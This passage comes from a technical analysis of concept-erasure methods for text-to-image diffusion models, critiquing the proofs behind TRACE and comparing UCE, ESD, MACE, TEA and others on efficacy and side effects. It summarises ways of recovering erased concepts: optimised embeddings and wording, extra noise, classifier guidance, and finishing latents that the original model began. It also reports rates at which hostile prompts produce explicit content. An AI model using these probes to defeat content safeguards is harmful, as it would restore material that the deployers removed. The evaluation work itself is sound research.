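Both words now go to (0.8, 0.4), halfway between their old positions. This satisfies the equations in Theorem 3.1, but "object" no longer has the keys and values it had in the original model. The edited model would draw the same things for both words, but they might not be what the original model drew for "object".

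TRACE's choice of neutral word makes this worse. Carter uses the marker that ends a prompt because it usually stands for an "empty" concept, but every prompt contains it. Stable Diffusion also pads prompts with this marker, so it fills 71 of the 77 positions in "the cat on the sofa" and 76 in the empty prompt. The markers' vectors vary with the prompt, but the first formula shifts any that overlap with the target's vector. Carter acknowledges that the edit may alter unrelated words, scales it down by a factor between 0 and 1, and relies on later training to repair the damage. But with a factor of one half, the target in the example would stop at (0.8, 0.4), short of the neutral word.

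### Leaving other prompts alone

Carter offers a separate guarantee for unrelated prompts. Theorem 3.3 assumes that the noise predictor is $L$-Lipschitz in its parameters, which means that changing the weights by $\Delta\theta$ changes a prediction by at most $L\|\Delta\theta\|$. The claim is then that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta(x_0\mid q)\,\|\,M_{\theta'}(x_0\mid q)\big)\le L\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

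for any prompt $q$ unrelated to the target. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

The bound doesn't follow from the assumption, as a toy generator of one-pixel pictures shows. Its network always predicts the number $\theta$, and its picture is $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Here $L=1$. Changing $\theta$ by 0.1 produces a divergence of $0.1^2/(2\times0.1^2)=0.5$, five times the supposed maximum, and the divergence grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

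A different bound does follow if the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. The divergence between two trajectories is the sum of the average divergences at their steps. At each step the two models draw from Gaussians with the same spread $\sigma_t$, which diverge by the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. If $a_t$ is the factor in front of the prediction in the sampling formula, then

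$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le L^2\|\Delta\theta\|^2\sum_t\frac{a_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and $\sigma_t^2=1-\alpha_t$, the sum is a little under 10 (leaving out the last step, which adds no noise). Carter's linear bound is then safe only when $L\|\Delta\theta\|$ is below about 0.1. Guidance lowers this limit. At a scale of 7.5, the two predictions have weights of 7.5 and −6.5, so the combined error can be up to 14 times that of a single prediction, and the limit falls to about 0.0005. For the many samplers that add no fresh noise, including the one Lu and colleagues used for MACE, the assumption gives no bound on the divergence.

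A better proof wouldn't fix the guarantee, because the assumption doesn't depend on the prompt, so any limit it implies for church prompts also applies to cat prompts. Suppose the original model draws a cat for 99% of cat prompts and the edited model does so for 1%. The two distributions diverge by at least 4.5, so if the theorem were right, $L\|\Delta\theta\|$ would have to be at least 4.5. The guarantee for church prompts would then also allow a divergence of 4.5, which is enough for the share of churches to fall from 99% to 1%.

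A useful guarantee has to mention the prompts it protects. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* allows only changes with $\Delta W\,b=0$ for every vector $b$ on a list of words to keep, which leaves the keys and values of those vectors exactly as they were. In the two-number example, with the neutral word on the list, this gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.8&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

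and this edit does what the other two don't:

| Edit | Target goes to | Neutral word goes to |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| TRACE's algorithm | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.36, 1.28) |
| Proposition 3.2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Protecting the neutral word | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Two dimensions leave no room for a third word, though. The last edit sends (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.4). Stable Diffusion's text vectors have 768 dimensions, which leaves more room, but a long enough list uses it up. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of directions open to such an edit is 768 minus the number of independent vectors on the list. If the target's vector is a mixture of vectors on the list, no exact edit exists. Methods then treat some directions that the kept words barely use as free, which degrades the kept words. To fix this, Li and colleagues shorten the list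 to the words that the erasure would move more than average, then add slight variations of those words.

In practice the protection is good but not exact. *Double Projections* erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased class fell from 85.9% to 0.8%, and recognition of the other nine fell by 2.4 percentage points. With UCE the figures were 7.8% and 6.7 points. In theory, recognition shouldn't have fallen at all for the words on the list. The paper attributes this drop in the other classes to the text encoder, which produces different vectors for the same word depending on its position and the words around it.

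### Traces of the target in the surrounding words

The same mixing also complicates erasure, because the vectors after the target's carry information about it. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that this includes the padding. In "the cat on the sofa", 74 of the 77 positions come after "cat" and can carry traces of it. An edit that changes only the vector for "cat" leaves the traces in "sofa", the end marker and the padding.

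These traces can be enough to draw the target, as the puppy in MACE showed. Yu and colleagues likewise found that blanking out a single word's vector doesn't alter the picture's overall content, though blanking out the marker that begins the prompt does. Blanking out padding had much less effect than blanking out words, and the effect shrank with distance from the last word. They also found that the words mostly determine a picture's content and the padding its style, which matters if the target is a style such as Van Gogh's. According to *STEDiff* (2026), earlier studies found the padding vectors so entangled that no single concept can be changed in isolation.

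How an edit affects the traces depends on their form. If the encoder just added a tenth of the "cat" vector to the vector for "sofa", an edit that turned "cat" into "object" and changed nothing else would also turn the trace into a tenth of "object". But the encoder's layers are nonlinear, so some of the trace will point in directions that the edit doesn't change. UCE edits still remove most objects in the usual tests, so the traces presumably often overlap substantially with the target's own vector.

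Lu and colleagues directly address the traces that a concept leaves in the surrounding words. For the target "airplane", a least-squares edit maps the keys and values of the other words in a prompt to those the same words have when "sky" replaces "airplane". This covers the positions that Theorem 3.1 leaves out. The edit does not target the keys and values of "airplane" itself, which small adapters are later trained to handle. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with this edit alone, a face detector still recognised 67.8% of them, compared with 96.5% before. The complete method reduced that to 4.3%. Editing the surrounding words is therefore not enough, and even the complete method does not achieve equality.

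Another option is to change the text encoder so that the traces never reach the image generator. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains the encoder on pairs of prompts, one with the target and one that describes the same scene without it. A second network, the discriminator, predicts which kind of prompt each individual vector came from, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions wrong. A penalty keeps the vectors for prompts without the target close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

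Farashah and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding words matter when erasing explicit content. They trained one version on all positions in the prompt except the padding and another on only the words that carry the target concept. Hostile prompts produced explicit content 1.1% of the time with the first version and 11.8% with the second, compared with 92.6% with the original model. The second version did slightly less harm to image quality on ordinary captions.

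In place of equality, Farashah and colleagues prove a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the edited model draws the target for prompts that used to evoke it, and $R_a$ the probability for prompts that never did. Then

$$R_c\le R_a+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

where $d_{\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference that any classifier in a family $\mathcal H$ can find between how often it flags the embeddings of the two sets. If no classifier can tell the sets apart, the two probabilities are equal. This argument is sounder than Theorem 3.1, because it covers the whole embedding and tolerates an imperfect match. The family has to include the classifiers that flag an embedding whenever the generator would draw the target from it with more than a given probability.

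The bound is uninformative if the family contains every possible classifier. As the last section described, two different prompts almost surely have different internal states in networks of this kind, so some classifier can separate the two sets perfectly. Then $d_{\mathcal H}=2$, and the bound guarantees only that $R_c$ is at most $R_a+1$. A smaller family can make the bound informative, but Farashah and colleagues don't measure $d_{\mathcal H}$ for the family it needs. They used linear classifiers on averaged vectors, which still separated the two kinds of prompt after training, though less well than before, so the evidence that the method works comes from the images.

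For styles, that evidence is mixed. Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how different the edited model's images looked from the original model's for the same prompts. After they erased Van Gogh with TEA, the difference was 0.40 for prompts that named him and 0.18 for prompts that named other artists, compared with 0.25 and 0.05 for UCE. TEA therefore changed both sets of images more than UCE did.

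### Other words for the same thing

Theorem 3.1 covers a single word, but some names are longer. *Double Projections* reports that UCE's official code edits only the last token (a word or part of one) of a name. This works for "Van Gogh" but not for "golf ball". With "sphere" as the neutral word, the model in effect received "golf sphere" and kept drawing golf balls, which the classifier recognised in 56% of images. For "cassette player", the rate was 12%. Editing every token of the name reduced the rate to 2% in one of the two cases.

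Synonyms have separate embeddings, so an edit to the target's vector affects them only as far as they overlap with it. Lu and colleagues tested three synonyms for each of ten objects. After UCE had erased "automobile", CLIP recognised an automobile in 4.7% of the images prompted with the name but in 37.3% of those prompted with synonyms. For cats, the rates were almost the same (2.4% and 2.6%). The amount of overlap may explain the difference between the two objects. If so, the same side effect damages unrelated words and extends the erasure to synonyms, and a method that confines its edit more tightly to the target's vector will leave more synonyms that still produce the concept.

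A natural response is to find the other words that evoke the target and erase them too. RECE does this by repeatedly finding and erasing embeddings that still evoke the target. PARSE, the method of Saha and colleagues, ranks the vocabulary by how closely each word's effect on the denoising matches the target's, then checks pictures the model generates for each of the top words. If the target is "apple", "fruit" ranks high, but its pictures don't consistently show apples, so PARSE keeps the word. PARSE removes the first set of directions from the values, leaving the keys unchanged, and then searches for new embeddings that bring the target back. It erases another direction only if enough of the new embedding lies outside both the directions already erased and those of the words to keep.

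This rule protects other words, but it also limits the erasure. "A small whiskered pet that purrs" contains only words that anyone would want to keep, so an edit that leaves their values alone may well leave the description working. The rule also runs into the shortage of room that Li and colleagues described. PARSE defines the words to keep as the entire rest of the vocabulary, but tens of thousands of words would fill the space and leave no direction to erase, so in practice the set has to be smaller or approximate. These replies extend name-level erasure to many more names, but they don't show that no remaining text can produce the target.

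### Other routes into the picture

Newer models don't pass text through cross-attention in the way the proof assumes. In FLUX, a large image generator from Black Forest Labs, text and image positions attend to each other in shared self-attention layers. Farashah and colleagues describe two routes for the text, a CLIP encoder that supplies one summary vector for the whole prompt and a T5 encoder that supplies the sequence of word vectors. T5 encodes each word using the words on both sides of it, so the vectors for words before the target also contain information about it. An edit that makes two words equivalent on one route can leave them distinct on the other.

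The proof still works here if its condition is moved upstream to the generator's text inputs. If these are all the same for the two prompts, the induction holds for any architecture, because nothing else the generator receives distinguishes the prompts. Farashah and colleagues put the encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX without further training. The share of hostile prompts that produced explicit content, as measured by one detector, fell from 66% to 25%, though some of the images it still flagged showed only clothed people.

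*Double Projections* edits an even earlier stage, the encoders' embedding layers, where each word gets its first vector before the encoder adds positions or mixes in other words. On FLUX, recognition of the erased objects fell from 90.6% to 1.0% on average, while recognition of the other objects fell by only 0.6 points. Churches were the exception and were still recognised in 12% of images, which may be partly because their neutral word was "temple".

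An exact edit at this point would fully satisfy the longer condition, since every later calculation would be the same for "cat" as for "object". But it would be equivalent to the find-and-replace rule from the last section, which leaves the model as able to draw cats as before.

The longer condition even requires the model to keep its ability to draw the concept, because the edited model has to treat the neutral word and the empty prompt exactly as the original did. If the original sometimes drew a cat for no prompt at all, the edited model has to do so equally often. The edit changes only the key and value matrices, so self-attention and the other layers that produce fur and whiskers keep their original weights. *ACE* (2025) similarly notes that blocking a word's influence fails if the concept's features appear when the word isn't in the prompt.

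Carter's theorem guarantees only that the target is erased "in the sense of distributional indistinguishability", which is enough for some purposes. A company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text needs to worry only about names, synonyms and descriptions. But anyone who downloads the model can supply a starting latent or an unfinished picture, and making the names equivalent guarantees very little against those inputs. ESD-u at least changes the right part of the network, the layers outside cross-attention, though it does more damage to other concepts.

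## Why the condition covers every denoising step

Theorem 3.1 requires matching keys and values at every denoising step, and Carter's sentence about representation covers the whole generation process. The argument for covering every step, even though only the last latent becomes a picture, is based on three facts about diffusion models.

The U-Net keeps nothing from one denoising step to the next, so it matches each word of the prompt against the new latent at every step. If an edit blocked the word "cat" only during the first ten of 50 steps, the word could still influence the image during the other 40.

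Each step also passes its latent to the next. The word's effect at step 1 can remain in the latent, and later steps build on it even if they no longer respond to the word. An edit that worked only from step 11 onwards would start from a latent that the word had already shifted towards an image of a cat.

Generation can also start or resume midway, because the network learned each step as a separate task and will accept any latent with any step number. Common software alters photographs by adding some noise to the user's picture and running only the later steps with a new prompt. The early steps never run, so an erasure that affected only those steps would do nothing.

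Blocking the concept at some denoising steps doesn't protect the others. Whether the edited model must also match the original at every step depends on which version of the criterion is used.

### Equal steps and equal pictures

Write $F_t(z,p)$ for the latent that the original model produces from the latent $z$ at step $t$ with the prompt $p$, and $F'_t$ for the same update in the edited model. (If the sampler adds fresh noise, give both models the same noise.) As before, $p_u$ is the prompt with the neutral word in place of the target. Suppose that

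$$F'_t(z,p)=F_t(z,p_u)\quad\text{for every latent } z \text{ and every step } t$$

The induction behind Theorem 3.1 then still applies, because both runs start from the same noise, and if their latents agree at one step, they agree at the next. Equal updates at every step are therefore enough to guarantee equal pictures, even if the edit lies outside cross-attention.

Real edits only come close to equality. Suppose the updates differ by at most $\delta$, and no step of the original model widens the gap between two latents by more than a factor $\Lambda$. After 50 steps the gap is at most

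$$\delta\,(1+\Lambda+\Lambda^2+\dots+\Lambda^{49})$$

This comes to $50\,\delta$ if $\Lambda=1$ and about $209\,\delta$ if $\Lambda=1.05$. In the second case, a difference introduced at the first step can grow almost elevenfold by the end, while one introduced at the last step does not grow. If $\Lambda$ is below 1, early differences shrink.

Equal updates aren't strictly necessary for the finished pictures to match, because a later step can undo an earlier difference. In a toy generator with two steps, each latent is a single number. With the neutral word, the original model leaves the latent unchanged at both steps. With the target's name, the edited model adds 1 at the first step and subtracts 1 at the second. From the same starting noise, the finished pictures always match, but the latents differ by 1 after the first step. If the starting noise is a standard Gaussian, a probe given only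 the latent from after the first step can identify the word correctly 69% of the time.

Name-level and text-level erasure concern only the finished images, so they allow the concept to be represented at intermediate denoising steps. Activation-level erasure does not, because it covers those steps too. Training-level erasure concerns the weights, and every step uses the same weights, so it makes little sense to ask which steps it covers.

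Input-level erasure is harder to place, because its inputs include unfinished pictures. Suppose the edited model, given any latent at any step, has to finish it exactly as the original would with the neutral word. With one step to go, this means that the last updates are equal. With two steps to go, it means that

$$F_1\big(F'_2(z,p),\,p_u\big)=F_1\big(F_2(z,p_u),\,p_u\big)$$

If $F_1$ never maps two different latents to the same result, the second-to-last updates must also be equal, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. Samplers that add no fresh noise approximately follow a differential equation whose paths never cross, so they meet this condition if their steps are small enough. For them, equality at every step is necessary once anyone can resume a run. The toy generator fails this test, since its result is 1 too low if someone resumes it before the second step.

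Even exact equality wouldn't amount to input-level erasure, because the original might well finish a half-drawn cat when the prompt has the word "object".

In one proposition, *EraseFlow* (2025) derives a condition for every timestep and concludes from it that the concept is "completely erased". The proof starts from a sum over the steps that must be the same for every trajectory, and infers that each term is zero. But terms can cancel, as the +1 and −1 do in the toy generator, so the inference needs more support. It would hold if each term compared two probability distributions for the same step, since both must add up to one. The proof also evaluates the sum on trajectories that the original model produced with the safe prompt. Few of those are likely to pass through a half-formed cat, so training on them gives little evidence about the latents that matter most for input-level erasure.

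### When a concept becomes visible in the latent

How much an early step matters depends on how much of the concept the latent contains by then. Suppose the prompt with "cat" always leads to a picture at $+m$ on some axis, and the prompt with the neutral word to one at $-m$. Let $a$ be the signal share, which is the $\bar\alpha_t$ of the mixing formula. The latent at that step is then

$$x_t=\pm\sqrt a\,m+\sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon$$

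If both prompts are equally likely, the best guess is to go by the sign of $x_t$. It is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(m\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian falls below $x$. For $m=1$, the guess is right 54% of the time at $a=0.01$, 84% at $a=0.5$ and 99.9% at $a=0.9$. For $m=10$, it is already right 84% of the time at $a=0.01$, when the latent would look like pure noise to anyone.

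A value like 10 is plausible because small differences add up across the 16,384 numbers of a latent. If the two pictures have values of +0.1 and −0.1 in each of 10,000 places, the combined $m$ is $0.1\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=10$. So a difference that covers much of the picture shows up early even if it is faint, and a small detail shows up late unless it is very strong.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses the case $m=1$ as a problem in dynamics, in which the latent behaves like a ball in a landscape that changes shape. At first the landscape has one valley, in the middle, and the ball rolls back if random noise pushes it to one side. Once the signal share passes $\sqrt2-1$, or about 41%, the middle becomes a ridge with a valley on either side, and the ball settles in one of them. Random pushes have the most effect around this critical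 time because the ridge amplifies them. Earlier pushes mostly die out, so in real models, too, later steps can undo some early differences.

The change is more gradual than this picture suggests. At a signal share of 41%, before the valley has split, the formula above gives 80%, so the latent already contains a good deal of information about where it will end up. There is no particular step at which this information first appears.

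Raya and Ambrogioni also tested trained models by starting the denoising late. On five collections of small images, quality stayed roughly level until the start passed a threshold, then fell sharply. In one test with pictures of faces and ten denoising steps, starting at step 400 of 1,000 instead of step 900, from random latents with the right averages and correlations, improved the FID from 36.7 to 23.8. The early steps seem to contribute little in these models, but the models took no text prompt. Early steps may well matter more with a prompt, because guidance pulls the latent in the same direction at each step, while random pushes tend to cancel.

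Different features also settle at different times. In the same trained models, the split between two particular pictures came considerably later than the first threshold. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, propose measuring this by adding noise to a finished picture up to some step, denoising it, and checking whether the new picture shares a feature with the old one. With a little noise, a brown cat comes back as a brown cat. With more noise, it still comes back as a cat, but of any colour, and with a lot more it can come back as anything. The critical window for "cat" is the range of steps from which the model returns cats of all kinds but nothing else.

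Li and Chen proved that such windows exist for data that form separate clusters, under some conditions on the clusters' shape. The window depends roughly on the logarithm of the distances between clusters, so clusters that lie far apart separate early in generation and close ones separate late. The two-cluster formula behaves the same way, since the signal first matches the noise at a share of about $1/m^2$.

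Li and Chen also tried the measurement on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 250 pictures of brightly coloured cars on an empty street, 500 denoising steps, and CLIP to label the features. As the added noise increased from 480 to 490 steps' worth, the share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25%. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490, and agreement on colour fell more gradually between 450 and 470. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so the model settles the background and the size within about the first 30 of the 500 steps and the colour in the next 20. At that point the signal share in Stable Diffusion's noise schedule is still around 1%. Li and Chen call the experiment preliminary, and since every prompt asked for a car, it doesn't show when the model settles on drawing a car. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the early steps contain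 only shapeless noise.

### Finishing a picture that another model began

Lu and colleagues tested the later steps directly in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. They ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps on a target concept with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, saved the latent, and had a model with that concept erased run the remaining steps from there. A classifier then checked the finished images for the target. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the target, with each model's accuracy on unrelated concepts for comparison.

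| Model that finishes | Erased model runs all 50 steps | Original runs first 5 | Original runs first 10 | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
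| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The signal share is only about 2% after 5 steps and about 4% after 10. By the two-cluster formula with $m=10$, that is enough to identify the concept 91% and 98% of the time, respectively. It is evidently also enough for the UCE model to generate a golf ball or a Van Gogh in its last 45 steps. The ordinary test never shows this because the edited model's own first steps have already moved the latent elsewhere. A low score in that test can therefore depend on what happens in the first few steps.

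The two handover points also separate methods that look alike in the ordinary test, where ESD-x and ESD-u are within three points of each other. When the handover moves from step 5 to step 10, recognition rises by 17 points for ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, but by 4 for ESD-u, which changes everything else. This fits the second of the three facts, that once the concept is in the latent, the layers outside cross-attention can carry it forward without the word. STEREO looks almost as thorough as gradient ascent at step 5, but recognition rises to 21.2% at step 10. A result from this test therefore means little without its handover point, since every method would score 78% if the original model ran all 50 steps.

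The 42.7% doesn't prove that the UCE edit failed, because an edit that satisfied the equality condition perfectly might score just as high. The condition allows the edited model to do whatever the original would do if someone replaced the target's name with the neutral word after step 5. That is the right comparison for name-level erasure, and the unedited model's 78% doesn't supply it, because that model finishes the picture it began. The original model also put the first traces of the concept into the latent, so the test measures whether the later steps can develop a concept, not whether they could introduce one by themselves. Nor does it show which of the 40 or 45 remaining steps develop the concept, since it treats them as one block.

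Gradient ascent damaged the model generally, which may partly explain the low rates at the bottom of the table, since a model that draws everything badly will also finish a parachute badly. But the damage probably isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy on unrelated concepts after gradient ascent is about 70% of the figure for UCE. If general damage were the only difference, recognition at the first handover point should be roughly 30%, but Lu and colleagues found 1.1%.

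### The case for editing only the late steps

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the way images form. They leave the early steps alone, as MACE does, to protect other subjects that begin with a similar outline. *Set You Straight* (2025) introduces ANT, a method that trains the model to keep its original predictions in the early steps. In the middle and late steps, ANT reverses the direction of guidance for the target concept, so that the prompt pushes the latent away from it. In an ablation, erasing at all steps removed more of the target but preserved less of the rest.

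*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on the older method ESD by training it on different parts of the denoising process.

| Steps used in training | Successful erasures (%) | Success of hostile prompts (%) | FID (lower is better) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2 | 73.7 | 15.4 | 2,557 |
| Last 70% | 85.9 | 80.9 | 15.2 | 2,072 |
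| First 70% | 90.4 | 57.7 | 69.7 | 1,355 |

Training on the first 70% wrecked the model, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its good erasure scores to that collapse. This supports the claim that the early steps are delicate. The first two rows are the relevant comparison for late editing, and they show image quality improving only slightly (15.2 against 15.4) while hostile prompts succeed more often. In this experiment, leaving out the earliest steps mainly saved time. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which concentrates on late steps and also trains on varied prompts, beats ESD on both erasure and image quality, but it changes several things at once.

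There is no agreement on where "late" begins. *GRACE* (2026) trains only between steps 800 and 400 of 1,000, on the grounds that noisier latents carry little meaning and cleaner ones leave little room for change. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, these steps have signal shares of about 4% to 43%. By step 800, about ten of the usual 50 sampling steps are over, and the UCE model already generated the target in 62.1% of images when it continued from the original model's latent. Such latents therefore carry information about the target that the model can use, even though a person can't see it.

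*SDErasure* chooses the steps separately for each concept, because Miao, Fang and colleagues found that each concept depends on a small set of critical timesteps. They find these steps with a diffusion classifier, which identifies a picture's content by checking which prompt most helps the model predict its noise. A further term in the training loss preserves the early predictions. They report an FID of 6.74, compared with 9.51 before, while still removing the target. The two-cluster example suggests why a single cut-off can't suit every target, because an object that fills the frame separates from its neutral word much earlier than a small logo does. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) likewise treats it as established that the steps play different roles.

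In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) use the same observation, that outlines form before details, to argue for intervening in the first half of denoising. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, changing a single early prediction diverts the whole trajectory, so a small correction can be enough. They first edit cross-attention in closed form, then train the self-attention layers and the query matrices on latents from the first 50% of steps, so that this second correction depends on the latent rather than the words. To protect other content, they penalize changes to the predictions for an empty prompt. Zhang and colleagues' collapsed model had no such penalty, which may be why early training went so much worse there.

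A more basic problem with late editing is that it reproduces the set-up of Lu and colleagues' experiment, which uses the original predictions for the first steps and the edited ones for the rest. If a UCE edit took effect only after step 10, the classifier would presumably still find the target in something like 62% of images. Making the concept's name equivalent to a neutral word isn't enough at that stage, because the latent is already developing into a cat. A late edit has to push the latent away from the concept, as ANT does.

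### TRACE against its own criterion

Carter favors editing late in the denoising process. After the closed-form edit, TRACE trains the model with a loss meant to change its predictions only once the picture's overall shape has settled, to spare other concepts that begin with the same shape. In Carter's ablation, TRACE scored 85.6 with this constraint and 82.5 without it. This is some evidence that the constraint helps, but not that it helps for the reason Carter gives.

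Under Corollary 3.4, the latents before the cut-off are the same as in the original model. This is desirable for a prompt about churches, but for "a cat on a sofa" it contradicts the requirement of "no distinguishable representation" throughout generation, because the early latents are exactly those of a model that draws cats. The early predictions are also unchanged, so they still show a vague cat at steps where the original model, given the neutral word, would have predicted something else.

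Erasing a concept only in the late steps can also violate the efficacy condition, even though that condition concerns only finished images. Suppose the late steps reliably turn the cat into something else. The picture still has the composition set in the early steps, perhaps with a cat-sized animal curled up in the middle of the sofa. The original model, given "an object on a sofa", would often have produced a different composition. Someone who compared many pictures could then tell which word was in the prompt, although no picture shows a cat. Preserving the layout therefore conflicts with making the concept's name equivalent to a neutral word, at least when the two words lead to different layouts.

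Strictly speaking, the corollary doesn't describe the model that TRACE produces. The closed-form edit acts at every step, so it alters the early latents before the late-stage training begins. The training then adjusts weights that the early steps also use. The network receives the step number and can learn to behave differently at different steps, but nothing guarantees that the early steps will stay unchanged. *Set You Straight* reports that training only on late steps still altered the early ones, probably because of the shared weights. Running the original network up to the cut-off and the edited one after it would leave the early steps unchanged, but everyone who downloaded the model would then also have the original network, which can draw a cat if it runs for every step.

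The sum in Carter's printed training objective also runs over the high step numbers. Since the steps count down from $T$ to 0, those are the early steps, which the method is supposed to spare. The mistake may be in the formula and not in the code, since it is easy to make when the numbering runs backwards. But if the code follows the formula, the ablation's gain from 82.5 to 85.6 came from training on the early steps, and it would count in favour of Chen and colleagues' approach instead of Carter's.

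## Avoiding a concept and removing it

An edit can keep cats out of the pictures in two ways, whichever denoising steps it covers. Lu and colleagues, who ran the handover experiment, call these guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Avoidance redirects the model when a prompt asks for a cat, so that the word "cat" no longer leads to cats. Destruction leaves the guidance intact and makes the model unlikely to draw a cat whatever the input. It does this by lowering the unconditional likelihood of cats, which is the probability that one appears when the prompt is empty.

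Destruction is a weaker notion than removal, which so far has meant that the model no longer has the means to represent or draw the concept. Lu and colleagues describe lowering the concept's likelihood only as "potentially removing it entirely".

### Two factors in every picture

Bayes' rule separates the two mechanisms. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\;p(c\mid x)$$

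where $p(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw $x$ with an empty prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits the picture. The guidance formula has the same two parts. The prediction for the empty prompt leads the latent towards pictures that are likely in general, and the bracketed difference leads it towards pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes $p(c\mid x)$, and destruction changes $p(x)$.

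Suppose the original model draws a cat in 1% of its pictures when the prompt is empty, and the word "cat" multiplies the odds of a cat by 10,000. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 100:1, so 99% of the pictures for "cat" show one. An avoidance edit that cancels the word's effect brings that share back to 1%. A destruction edit that keeps the word's effect but cuts the empty-prompt share from 1% to one in ten million brings the share for "cat" to 0.1%. An ordinary output test would count both edits as successes.

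The two models behave differently when someone finds another input that also multiplies the odds of a cat by 10,000, such as an embedding that corresponds to no word. The model that merely avoids cats then draws one 99% of the time, while the other does so only 0.1% of the time. A concept that is merely avoided should therefore return by almost any other route, while one that has been destroyed should stay away. But an input that multiplied the odds by a billion would make the second model draw a cat 99% of the time too.

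The mechanisms should also produce different replacements. If the name no longer steers the latent towards cats, the pictures should be as varied as those for an empty prompt. If the name still does this but the model can hardly generate cats any more, the latent should end up at the nearest thing that is still likely, perhaps one kind of dog. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, calls this kind of replacement a "memory sink".

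### Looking for the concept by other routes

Lu and colleagues tested these predictions by applying seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generating more than 100,000 images. The targets were ten objects and three art styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). For every method, a classifier found the erased objects in less than 5% of the images generated from ordinary prompts. They then looked for the targets in other ways.

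Two of the probes search for inputs that evoke the target concept, one by adjusting an embedding and the other by trying different wording. A third keeps the ordinary prompt but adds more random noise than usual at each denoising step, because the noise may push the latent back to a concept that the edit steers it away from.

The fourth probe, classifier guidance, follows the definitions most closely. A small separate network learns to recognise the target in latents, and at each denoising step the probe nudges the latent in the direction that raises this network's confidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, this supplies a new $p(c\mid x)$ without changing the edited model's $p(x)$. The concept should return if the edit damaged only the model's own guidance.

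The table shows the percentage of images in which the classifier detected the target, as measured by Lu and colleagues. The last column shows each model's accuracy on concepts that were not erased.

| Method | Optimised embedding | Optimised wording | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
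| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | – | – | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |

UCE and gradient ascent behave much as expected from the two definitions. UCE's rate rises from 4.4% with ordinary prompts to 71.2% with an optimised embedding, and to 75.6% with guidance and noise together. The last figure is close to the 78% that the unedited model reached in the handover experiment. The rise makes sense because UCE changes only the keys and values in cross-attention. Gradient ascent stays at 0.6% with an optimised embedding and never exceeds 6.5% in the table.

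Selection may account for part of the noise results, because CLIP picked the best of 24 images for each prompt. With ordinary prompts, ESD-u produced the target in 1.0% of images. If every image had an independent 1% chance, at least one of the 24 would show the target 21% of the time without any extra noise. The measured rate with extra noise was 27.7%. The same calculation for UCE gives 66%, three times the measured rate, so the chances can't be equal and independent. Probably a few objects account for most of UCE's failures. Two samplers with the usual amount of fresh noise are a better comparison. UCE's rates with them were already 17% and 18%, so the extra noise added little, but it doubled ESD-u's rate from 13 or 14%. The low rates for gradient ascent are easier to trust, because picking the best image can only raise them.

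Classifier guidance has a weakness of its own, which is that the helper network has learned what the target looks like and could contribute some of it. It evidently can't draw the target by itself, since guidance produced it in only 3.7% of images after gradient ascent. (Optimised inputs raise a similar question, and so do the inversion studies discussed in the next section.)

### A picture with a hole in it

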